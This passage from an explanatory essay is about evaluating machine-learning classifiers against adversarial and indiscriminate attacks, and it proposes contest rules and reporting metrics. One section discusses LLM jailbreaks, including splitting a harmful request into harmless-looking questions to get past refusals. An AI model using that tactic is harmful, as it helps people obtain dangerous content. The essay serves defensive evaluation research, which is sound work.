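Limits also help researchers prove that a classifier is robust. The two-feature classifier rejects (0.8, 0.8), whose features add up to 1.6. If neither feature can change by more than 0.1, the sum can't fall below 1.4, which is still above the threshold of 1.2. The classifier must therefore reject every permitted version of this input. For a linear classifier with weights w1 to wn, a change of up to ε in each feature moves the score by at most

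ε·(|w1| + … + |wn|).

Without a limit, the attacker can move to (0, 0). But proofs are also possible for larger changes. The guarantee for monotonic classifiers covers any amount of added content, and the guarantee for RBF networks covers every input far enough from the training data.

### Starting points and pointless attacks

Convenience is a likely reason that evaluators who limit changes to an input start from a test set. The test set supplies thousands of inputs that are already labeled, while an indiscriminate attack would require the evaluator to generate new inputs and then find out which were malicious. Gilmer and colleagues document the practice of starting from test-set inputs but don't attribute it to convenience.

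Gilmer and colleagues also describe the test set attack, in which the attacker submits an unaltered input and hopes the classifier gets it wrong. RobustBench's top CIFAR-10 entry mislabelled 7.77 per cent of unaltered images, so someone submitting them at random would need about 13 attempts on average to find an error. Many of the defences that Gilmer and colleagues reviewed increased the error rate on unaltered inputs, which makes this attack easier. Against a malware detector, the attacker would send malware that it already misses.

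Simply removing the limit would make an evaluation useless. A spam filter has to accept legitimate email, so an attacker who could submit anything would succeed with a message from a colleague. Every usable filter would get the worst possible score, while one that blocked all email would get a perfect score. The evaluation must also check that the attacker's input belongs to the useful set, which can be much harder than measuring a distance.

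This explanation is partly an inference. Gilmer and colleagues require that a realistic contest between attacker and defender have no practical attack or defence that always succeeds, and they say that no obvious function can tell whether a change has preserved an image's content. But they don't claim that evaluators left indiscriminate attacks out for these reasons.

The field's history is probably another reason. Gilmer and colleagues trace the focus on small changes to a surprising 2013 result by Szegedy and colleagues, which was not motivated by security. They cite *Wild Patterns* for the observation that research on defences against such changes developed mostly without close connections to earlier work on machine-learning security. Many of the researchers who set the standard tests for image classifiers were therefore not starting from spam and malware, where attackers with no particular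 message had already come up.

### Which attackers have to make small changes?

Gilmer and colleagues argue that few real attackers are bound by the standard rules. They divide attackers by the inputs each is free to submit, which they call the action space.

| Action space | Starts from a given input? | What the attacker must achieve | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | Yes | People can't tell the result from the original | None that they found compelling |
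| Content-preserving perturbation | Yes | The content stays the same | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright detector |
| Non-suspicious input | No | The input seems genuine to people | Getting any member of a banned group past face recognition while guards watch |
| Content-constrained input | No | The input carries a certain kind of content or a working payload | Spam and malware |
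| Unconstrained input | No | Nothing further | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

An indiscriminate attacker can belong to any group that doesn't start from a given input. Gilmer and colleagues credit Barreno and colleagues with an earlier version of this distinction. A content constraint corresponds roughly to the useful set.

Researchers often justified studying small changes with the example of an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign to make self-driving cars crash. Gilmer and colleagues respond that such an attacker could more easily cover the sign with a bag or knock it down, which would work in any lighting and from any camera angle. They also find it implausible that malware authors would start from a randomly chosen malicious file and limit themselves to small changes in the defender's features.

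Even for someone who did need an invisible change, the usual distances would be a poor measure of visibility. Shifting an image sideways by one pixel is hard to notice but is a large change under any of these distances.

Gilmer and colleagues also tested a classifier of handwritten digits with the best defence then known under the standard rules. The defence was designed to withstand changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. They left the digit and the pixels around it unchanged and altered the rest of the background without limit. The digits remained readable, but accuracy under attack fell to zero. In another attack, they drew a line across the image at a random angle. Half the time, they needed about six attempts or fewer to cause an error, without using knowledge of the classifier's internals.

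Both attacks started with a real digit and kept it recognisable, so they weren't indiscriminate. But they show that a good score under one limit can be a poor guide to how a classifier handles larger changes, and an indiscriminate attacker has even more freedom than these attacks allowed.

The criticism applies mainly to research on image classifiers that claims to improve security. Gilmer and colleagues exempt some earlier work on spam, malware and network intrusion. They mention a study of spam filters that limited the number of changes but gave a realistic reason for the limit. A spammer who has to preserve a sales message has a reason to change few words.

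### Does the size of the blind spots matter?

Gilmer and colleagues suggest that a classifier should be easier to attack if its errors fill a larger volume of the space of inputs the attacker can submit. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, disagrees in a separate section of the paper. He thinks volume is usually irrelevant and that it matters more whether attackers can find an error easily, repeat it, and use it against other models.

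His example is a fast attack that calculates one change for each image. The resulting images fill zero volume, yet nearly every undefended model misclassifies them. This is a good objection to using volume as the only measure, but volume does matter to an attacker who sends random probes.

Goodfellow also argues that a defender should consider how often attacks occur. If attackers send a share p of the inputs, the expected accuracy is

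(1 − p)·(accuracy without an attack) + p·(accuracy under attack).

In one comparison of image classifiers, a defended model was better than an undefended one only if p was at least 7.1 per cent. That threshold applied to one attack, with a fixed limit on how much it could change each pixel. The same calculation could include an indiscriminate attack, but someone would first have to measure accuracy under that attack.

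### What attackers do in practice

Most attacks in deep-learning research use gradients, which measure how the classifier's score responds to a slight change in each feature. Apruzzese and colleagues looked for real attacks in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures. They found no evidence of incidents involving gradients or adversarial examples.

They then obtained data from a security company that uses deep learning to detect phishing websites, which imitate trusted sites to steal passwords or money. In July 2022, the detector could not confidently classify roughly 9,000 pages, so experts had to review them. Apruzzese and colleagues examined phishing pages from this group and found that the vast majority differed from anything in the training data. In a small subset of the rest, they found tricks that attackers have used for decades.

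These results fit the idea that classifiers fail on unfamiliar inputs, but they aren't evidence that attackers searched for blind spots. Apruzzese and colleagues attribute most of the failures to natural changes that the developers couldn't have predicted. The sample also consists of pages close to the decision boundary, where the detector was unsure, so it would miss attacks that got deep into the accepted region.

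*Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar detector, a commercial system that compares each website with those of known brands. If a site strongly resembles a brand's site but isn't one of its real pages, the system flags it as phishing. If the resemblance is weak, the system accepts the site, since it may belong to some other brand. Only the cases in between go to an analyst. A phishing page that looks like none of the known brands would therefore pass this part of the system without an analyst seeing it.

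But such a page might not fool anyone. Draganovic and colleagues obtained hundreds of phishing pages that had got past the system's stricter threshold, most of them poorly made. They showed a selection to 126 people without telling them the study was about phishing. Some well-made pages deceived most participants, including IT experts, while most participants easily recognised others.

Deployed systems can also be much harder to probe than those in the Louisville experiments. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detector, which has four layers and combines machine learning with other methods. The first layers block large-scale attacks, including those that rely on many queries. The response isn't immediate, so attackers may not learn which input caused it or whether machine learning was involved. Anchor Points would be hard to use against such a system because it relies on a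 clear answer to each probe.

The number of queries is only part of the effort an attack takes. Apruzzese and colleagues looked at a 2021 contest in which teams tried to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but was the last of the leading teams to submit, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. An attacker in a hurry might prefer the approach that used more queries.

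Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove real attackers don't use gradients. Undetected attacks don't appear in incident databases, and investigators may not be able to tell how an attacker produced a malicious page. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still cites their work for the lack of evidence of such attacks in network intrusion detection, and adds that outsiders aren't supposed to be able to query these detectors. It offers no new evidence about attackers.

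This evidence weakens the case for evaluating only small, carefully calculated changes. It also does little to show that attackers commonly train surrogates or collect anchor points. Practitioners at a 2022 research seminar told Apruzzese that "real attackers guess", and guessing is closer to random probing than to either of the Louisville attacks.

### Small changes as a first step

Defenders of the standard tests can reply, as Croce and colleagues do, that resistance to small changes is necessary even if it isn't enough. An indiscriminate attacker can also use slightly altered inputs, so a classifier must withstand them to stop every indiscriminate attack.

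But real classifiers always make some errors, and a defence that removes errors near known attacks can add errors elsewhere, as Incer and colleagues' monotonic classifier did. A defence can therefore score better against small changes while protecting less well against an indiscriminate attacker.

These tests also have a scientific rationale. According to Gilmer and colleagues, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy chose small changes as an easy-to-evaluate toy problem, hoping that its solution would carry over to harder ones. By 2018, Gilmer and colleagues thought this hope had failed, because the best defences had overfit to the particular measure and seemed not to work against other kinds of attack.

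In *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) draw a different lesson from the same history. They say that even the toy problem remains largely unsolved after a decade, and that if researchers can't make progress on a carefully defined problem, they have little hope of solving vaguer ones.

Researchers have mostly abandoned limits on the input when studying attacks on large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots. In a jailbreak, the attacker looks for any text that makes the model produce something harmful, such as instructions for making explosives. Rando and colleagues explain why a limit made sense for images but not for jailbreaks. An attacker can trivially change an image classifier's answer by replacing a cat with a dog, so the evaluator has to require that the altered image still show the cat. A chatbot should refuse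 to give instructions for making explosives whatever the input, so there is no original input that the attacker must preserve.

This resembles an indiscriminate attack, although the attacker wants a harmful output instead of an accepted input. Without the limit, evaluators often ask another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, and many such tests count any answer except a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is harmless. The effective attack rate has the same weakness. Rando and colleagues add that people still find better attacks on language models than automated methods do, so a model that passes an automated test may not be secure.

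They also consider several objections, including that the field has become harder only because researchers have started to work on real security problems. Another is that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent, since the model must never produce certain content. They answer that an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions, which makes "never" difficult to define or test.

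Rando and colleagues accept that attacks on poorly defined problems are worth demonstrating when the harm is clear, but for scientific progress they recommend formal problems with a measurable result. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* makes a similar recommendation. It also warns that fewer outsiders will be able to check whether a defence works because large models are expensive to run.

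These are good arguments for precise rules, but the rules don't have to limit attackers to small changes. Xu and colleagues' sandbox test put no limit on how far a file could change. An evaluator could write equally precise rules for an indiscriminate attack wherever a program can check whether an input is useful to the attacker. Such rules are much harder to write for spam, where someone has to judge whether a message would persuade anybody.

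## How can an evaluation include them?

An evaluation can include indiscriminate attacks if attackers may submit any input and someone independent of the classifier decides whether that input counts. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest of this kind for image classifiers.

### A contest with no starting image

Under the proposed contest rules, a defender enters a classifier that answers "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain" for any image. An attacker wins by finding an image that is plainly a bird but that the classifier labels a bicycle, or the reverse. The image can come from any source, and *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* (Brown and Olsson, 2018) suggests taking new photographs, rendering birds in 3D software, combining pictures or generating them with a model. Attackers also receive the classifier's full code,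 because the organisers wanted classifiers that make no confident errors, not just ones whose errors are hard to find.

Nobody has labelled a new image in advance, so at least three people look at each one. The image counts only if all of them are certain that it shows one of the two objects and not the other. The object must also be real, complete and unobstructed, and fill at least half the image. Requiring unanimity favours the defender. If each judge independently felt certain about 95 per cent of valid images, a panel of three would reject about 14 per cent of them. The rules also exclude random noise, so the static that fooled LeNet in Nguyen and colleagues' experiments wouldn't count.

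The classifier can abstain on an attacker's image without penalty, but a single confident error defeats it. To stop defenders from abstaining on everything, the organisers require the classifier to answer correctly on at least 80 per cent of a private set of ordinary images. That is lenient for a security filter, since a spam filter under the same rule could refer 200,000 of every million legitimate emails to a person.

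The first classifier to survive for 90 days would win half the prize money. The organisers planned to publish each week's attacks, and every new classifier would have to withstand all earlier attacks.

Before opening the contest, the organisers ran a warm-up with three fixed attacks that altered existing images. One rotated and shifted the image, trying many combinations. Another, called SPSA, made small changes to the pixels, using the classifier's scores to estimate which changes would help cause an error. The boundary attack used only the classifier's labels and searched along the decision boundary for a misclassified image close to the original. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, the organisers' project page, gives these accuracies, in per cent, when the classifier may abstain on a fifth of the images.

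| Classifier | Ordinary images | Rotation and shift | SPSA | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended, trained on bird and bicycle images | 98.8 | 49.5 | 2.5 | 8.0 |
| Undefended, trained on ImageNet | 100 | 92.2 | 1.6 | 4.0 |
| Zhang and Li, January 2019 | 100 | 99.5 | 100 | 95.0 |
| Qin and Uesato, December 2019 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

In April 2020 the organisers were still checking Qin and Uesato's entry and preparing to launch the open contest. According to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software that last checked the project in July 2024, the project's files last changed in September 2020. The project page lists no results from the open contest, which may never have begun. The perfect score therefore shows only that a classifier can withstand three attacks its designers knew about, not how long it would have lasted against people free to submit any picture of a bird.

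Other contests still required attackers to start from a given image. AIcrowd's *NIPS 2018 : Adversarial Vision Challenge (Untargeted Attack Track)* asked attackers for the smallest change that would fool a classifier. *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (2021) describes a contest that set no limit on how far attackers could change an image, but the organisers still chose the images.

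### Tests with unforeseen attacks

Evaluators can also test a classifier against kinds of attack that its designers did not prepare for. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, 2019, expanded in 2023) does this for image classifiers. It provides nineteen attacks and uses eight for the main score, and defenders may not train on any of those eight. The attacks include overlaying a wood-grain pattern on the image, adding snow, warping the image, and covering it with coloured polygons (the kaleidoscope attack). An algorithm with full access to the classifier adjusts each distortion to cause an error.

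The main score is the average accuracy under the eight attacks:

UA2 = [accuracy under attack 1 + … + accuracy under attack 8] / 8.

The table shows this score for some of the networks they tested, and their accuracy under the most damaging of the eight attacks. "Small pixel changes" is a standard test in which each pixel can change by up to 4/255. All figures are percentages.

| Network | Ordinary accuracy | Small pixel changes | Average of eight attacks | Worst of eight |
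|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.1 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| ResNet-50, trained against small pixel changes | 54.5 | 38.9 | 10.0 | 0.7 |
| ConvNeXt-base, trained against small pixel changes | 76.1 | 58.0 | 22.3 | 2.5 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, ordinary images only | 87.3 | 0.0 | 19.2 | 0.0 |
| DINOv2 ViT-large | 86.1 | 15.3 | 27.7 | 14.2 |

The standard test of resistance to small changes poorly predicts a network's average score against the eight attacks. ConvNeXt-V2-large fails the test completely, yet its average is almost twice that of the ResNet-50 trained to pass it. Resistance to small changes still has some relevance, because Kaufmann and colleagues find that the two measures are correlated across networks.

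The average over the eight attacks can also make a classifier look more robust than it is. The worst result matters more, because an attacker who can choose among the attacks will use the most effective one. ConvNeXt-base, for example, gets 47.9 per cent of images right under the wood-grain attack but only 2.5 per cent under the kaleidoscope attack, its worst result.

In the first version of their paper, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) found that training a network against one kind of attack can make it worse at resisting others. They trained networks against increasingly large pixel changes and scored them relative to networks trained against each attack. As the size of the changes in training increased from 4 to 32, the score against pixel changes rose from 72.1 to 88.1, but the average score against six other attacks fell from 42.3 to 31.8. Kang and colleagues say that their test does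 not guarantee robustness against every conceivable attack.

A longer list of attacks doesn't remove this limitation. Every attack in the collection takes an image and a setting of limited size, and produces an altered version of that image. A twentieth attack would produce more altered versions of the same test images without adding any photographs of different birds.

The two-feature classifier shows the gap. Suppose an evaluator takes every malicious training example and tries three alterations: changing each feature by less than 0.1, shrinking both features by 10 per cent, and swapping them. The features of every malicious example add up to at least 1.4. The first alteration leaves a sum above 1.2, the second leaves at least 1.26, and the third doesn't change the sum. The classifier rejects every altered example, so it gets a perfect score on all three tests, but it still accepts (0.9,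 0.1).

Some recent evaluations vary the permitted changes even less. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) tunes its defence to a limit on the change in each pixel, then tests it on "unseen threats", which are limits on two other mathematical distances. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) retests classifiers from RobustBench with a different set of permitted changes to each image. One classifier did better than its usual ranking suggested, so the ranking depends on which changes the evaluator allows.

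### A test for security classifiers

Microsoft's 2020 malware contest is a useful model for security filters. *Against All Odds* (2020), by a team that entered a detector, describes the rules. Each detector had to catch at least 90 per cent of malware and wrongly flag at most 1 per cent of harmless files. Attackers then tried to get 50 malicious programs past the detectors, and learned only whether each detector accepted or rejected a file.

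The organisers chose the 50 programs, so attackers couldn't switch to other malware. If they could have, they would have needed about ten attempts on average to get past a detector that only just met the 90 per cent requirement, using unaltered malware of the kind used to check that requirement.

An evaluator could change the rules to cover indiscriminate attacks as follows.

1. **Fix the attacker's purpose.** The evaluator writes down what an accepted input has to achieve, such as stealing saved passwords from a Windows computer or getting an automated program into a website. This defines the useful set. "Any malware" is too vague, because it leaves attackers and defenders to argue afterwards about whether a harmless oddity counts.
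2. **Build an independent check.** For malware, a sandbox can confirm the behaviour. For a bot test, the evaluator can confirm that a program really produced the mouse movement. Spam needs human judges, as in the bird-or-bicycle contest. Another classifier trained on the same data would be a poor check, since two such classifiers can share blind spots, as AlexNet and GoogLeNet did. To save work, the evaluator can check only the inputs that the classifier accepts.
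3. **Set a probing budget.** This should reflect what a real attacker could send before being stopped. Results at several budgets, say 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 probes, are more informative than one. Kang and colleagues found a similar problem with the size of a change: a network that seemed to resist warped images at small sizes failed at larger ones.
4. **Let attackers start anywhere.** They can build an input from scratch, alter a legitimate one, or submit known malware unchanged. The evaluator should count unaltered successes separately, because they reveal ordinary detection failures and involve no search.
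5. **Compare with random sampling.** Random inputs get the same budget and face the same check.

The random inputs in the last step should come from the useful set wherever possible. For the payload that needs an x1 of at least 0.6, the two-feature classifier accepts 40 per cent of useful inputs, but only 16 per cent of random points in the whole square are both accepted and useful. An attack with a 40 per cent success rate would look two and a half times as good as random sampling over the square, but it would be no better than choosing useful inputs at random. Its advantage would come entirely from knowing what the payload needs. For real malware, an evaluator could make random useful inputs by combining a working payload with randomly chosen pieces of harmless software and discarding the programs that no longer work.

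Attackers in this test see only accept-or-reject answers, so the test measures how many probes an outsider would need. Attackers in the bird-or-bicycle contest have the classifier's code, which gives them a better chance of discovering whether any weakness exists. An evaluator with enough time could run both kinds of test.

For classifiers that guard language models, an evaluator can likewise judge an attack by whether prohibited help gets through, without measuring how much the input has changed.

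### What to report

The most direct measure is the number of probes until the first useful input gets through. This number depends partly on luck, so the evaluator should repeat the attack and report the median and the share of runs that reached the probe limit without success. Leaving out failed runs makes an attack seem to need fewer probes than it does, and Lowd and Meek's query counts have this problem.

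Success per probe is the share of all submitted inputs that are both accepted and useful. It measures how efficient an attack is over a longer campaign. Unlike the effective attack rate, it counts the exploratory probes as well as the final batch.

The number of distinct weaknesses is harder to measure. Inserting a single page was enough to get many of Xu and colleagues' files past PDFrate, so many of their successful variants probably exploited the same error. Measuring how varied the inputs are doesn't give the number of weaknesses, because two very different inputs can succeed for the same reason. One option is to fix the cause of one success, remove every recorded input that the fix blocks, and repeat until none are left. The number of fixes is a rough count of the weaknesses. This count depends on how broad each fix is, so the evaluator should describe the fixes too.

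The evaluator should report false alarms alongside these figures, since a filter that blocks everything has no weaknesses by the other measures. False alarms should be measured on the same version of the classifier that the attackers faced, and should include legitimate inputs that the classifier refers to a person. Examples help readers judge how serious the false alarms are. *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022) lists story continuations that all four of its classifiers wrongly flagged, including a sentence about a cracked mirror.

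The last measure is how well the classifier resists a new search after retraining. The defender retrains it on the successful inputs, and the attacker searches again with the same budget. Retesting the old inputs would show only whether the classifier had memorised them. LeNet, for example, was still easy to fool with new images after training on earlier fooling images.

Suppose the defender of the two-feature classifier again responds by lowering the threshold from 1.2 to 0.8. Against the attacker whose payload needs an x1 of at least 0.6, the results change like this:

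| | Threshold 1.2 | Threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Useful inputs accepted | 40% | 5% |
| Average random useful inputs until first success | 2.5 | 20 |
| Legitimate training examples rejected | 0% | 0% |

The search now takes eight times as long, but (0.65, 0.05) still gets through. In both versions, the attacker exploits a single weakness: a low x2 can make up for a high x1. Rejecting any input with an x1 above 0.5 would remove this weakness. No legitimate training example has an x1 above 0.3, so the rule would cause no false alarms on the training data. If the evaluation had reported only the number of accepted inputs, the defender might have kept adjusting the threshold.

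### What it means to find nothing

If an attack finds nothing, the classifier may have no weakness or the search may have been too small. For random sampling, one can calculate how much the result rules out. If the classifier accepts a share p of the inputs, it rejects n independent random probes in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives an upper limit on p with 95 per cent confidence:

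p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

If the classifier rejects all 1,000 test inputs, it could still plausibly accept up to 0.3 per cent of such inputs. At that rate, an attacker who sent 100,000 would get about 300 through. A million rejections without an acceptance would lower the limit to about 3 in a million.

This limit applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the evaluator's sample. A search guided by the results of earlier probes can concentrate on inputs that random sampling almost never produces. Kang and colleagues compared random snow with snow that an algorithm had adjusted to fool the classifier. The random snow had little effect, but the adjusted snow caused the classifier to make errors with high confidence, even though the flakes were fainter.

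The formula doesn't apply to a guided search, because each probe depends on the earlier answers. The outcome also depends on which search the evaluator chooses. *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (2026) tested eight classifiers that read marks on ballots, using changes too small for people to notice. The SurFree attack halved the accuracy of four of them but failed on every input against another, CaiT, so an evaluator who used only SurFree would have given CaiT a perfect score. ADBA was the most effective label-only attack against CaiT.

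A defence can stop a search without correcting any errors. Brown and colleagues built one to show how little their warm-up proved. It adds slight random noise to each image and replaces the classifier's scores with 1 for the chosen label and 0 for the other. The noise keeps moving the decision boundary, so the boundary attack can't follow it. The rounded scores hide the effect of small changes, so SPSA can't estimate which direction to move in. This stopped both attacks completely, although the underlying network was the same. The same method couldn't stop the rotation attack, because that attack tries the possible changes by brute force.

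An evaluator who reports no successful attacks should also report the methods used, the number of probes, the hours people spent, what the attackers knew and what they stood to gain. A classifier's survival for 90 days means little if nobody tried to defeat it. Brown and colleagues planned to attract attackers by attaching a small prize to each of the most promising defences.

Even a large and varied search can't prove that no useful input gets through. A proof would have to cover every useful input, which requires a mathematical description of the whole set. Someone might be able to write that description for some security filters, such as a bot test whose inputs have known ranges, but it would be much harder to describe every recognisable bird or every persuasive email.
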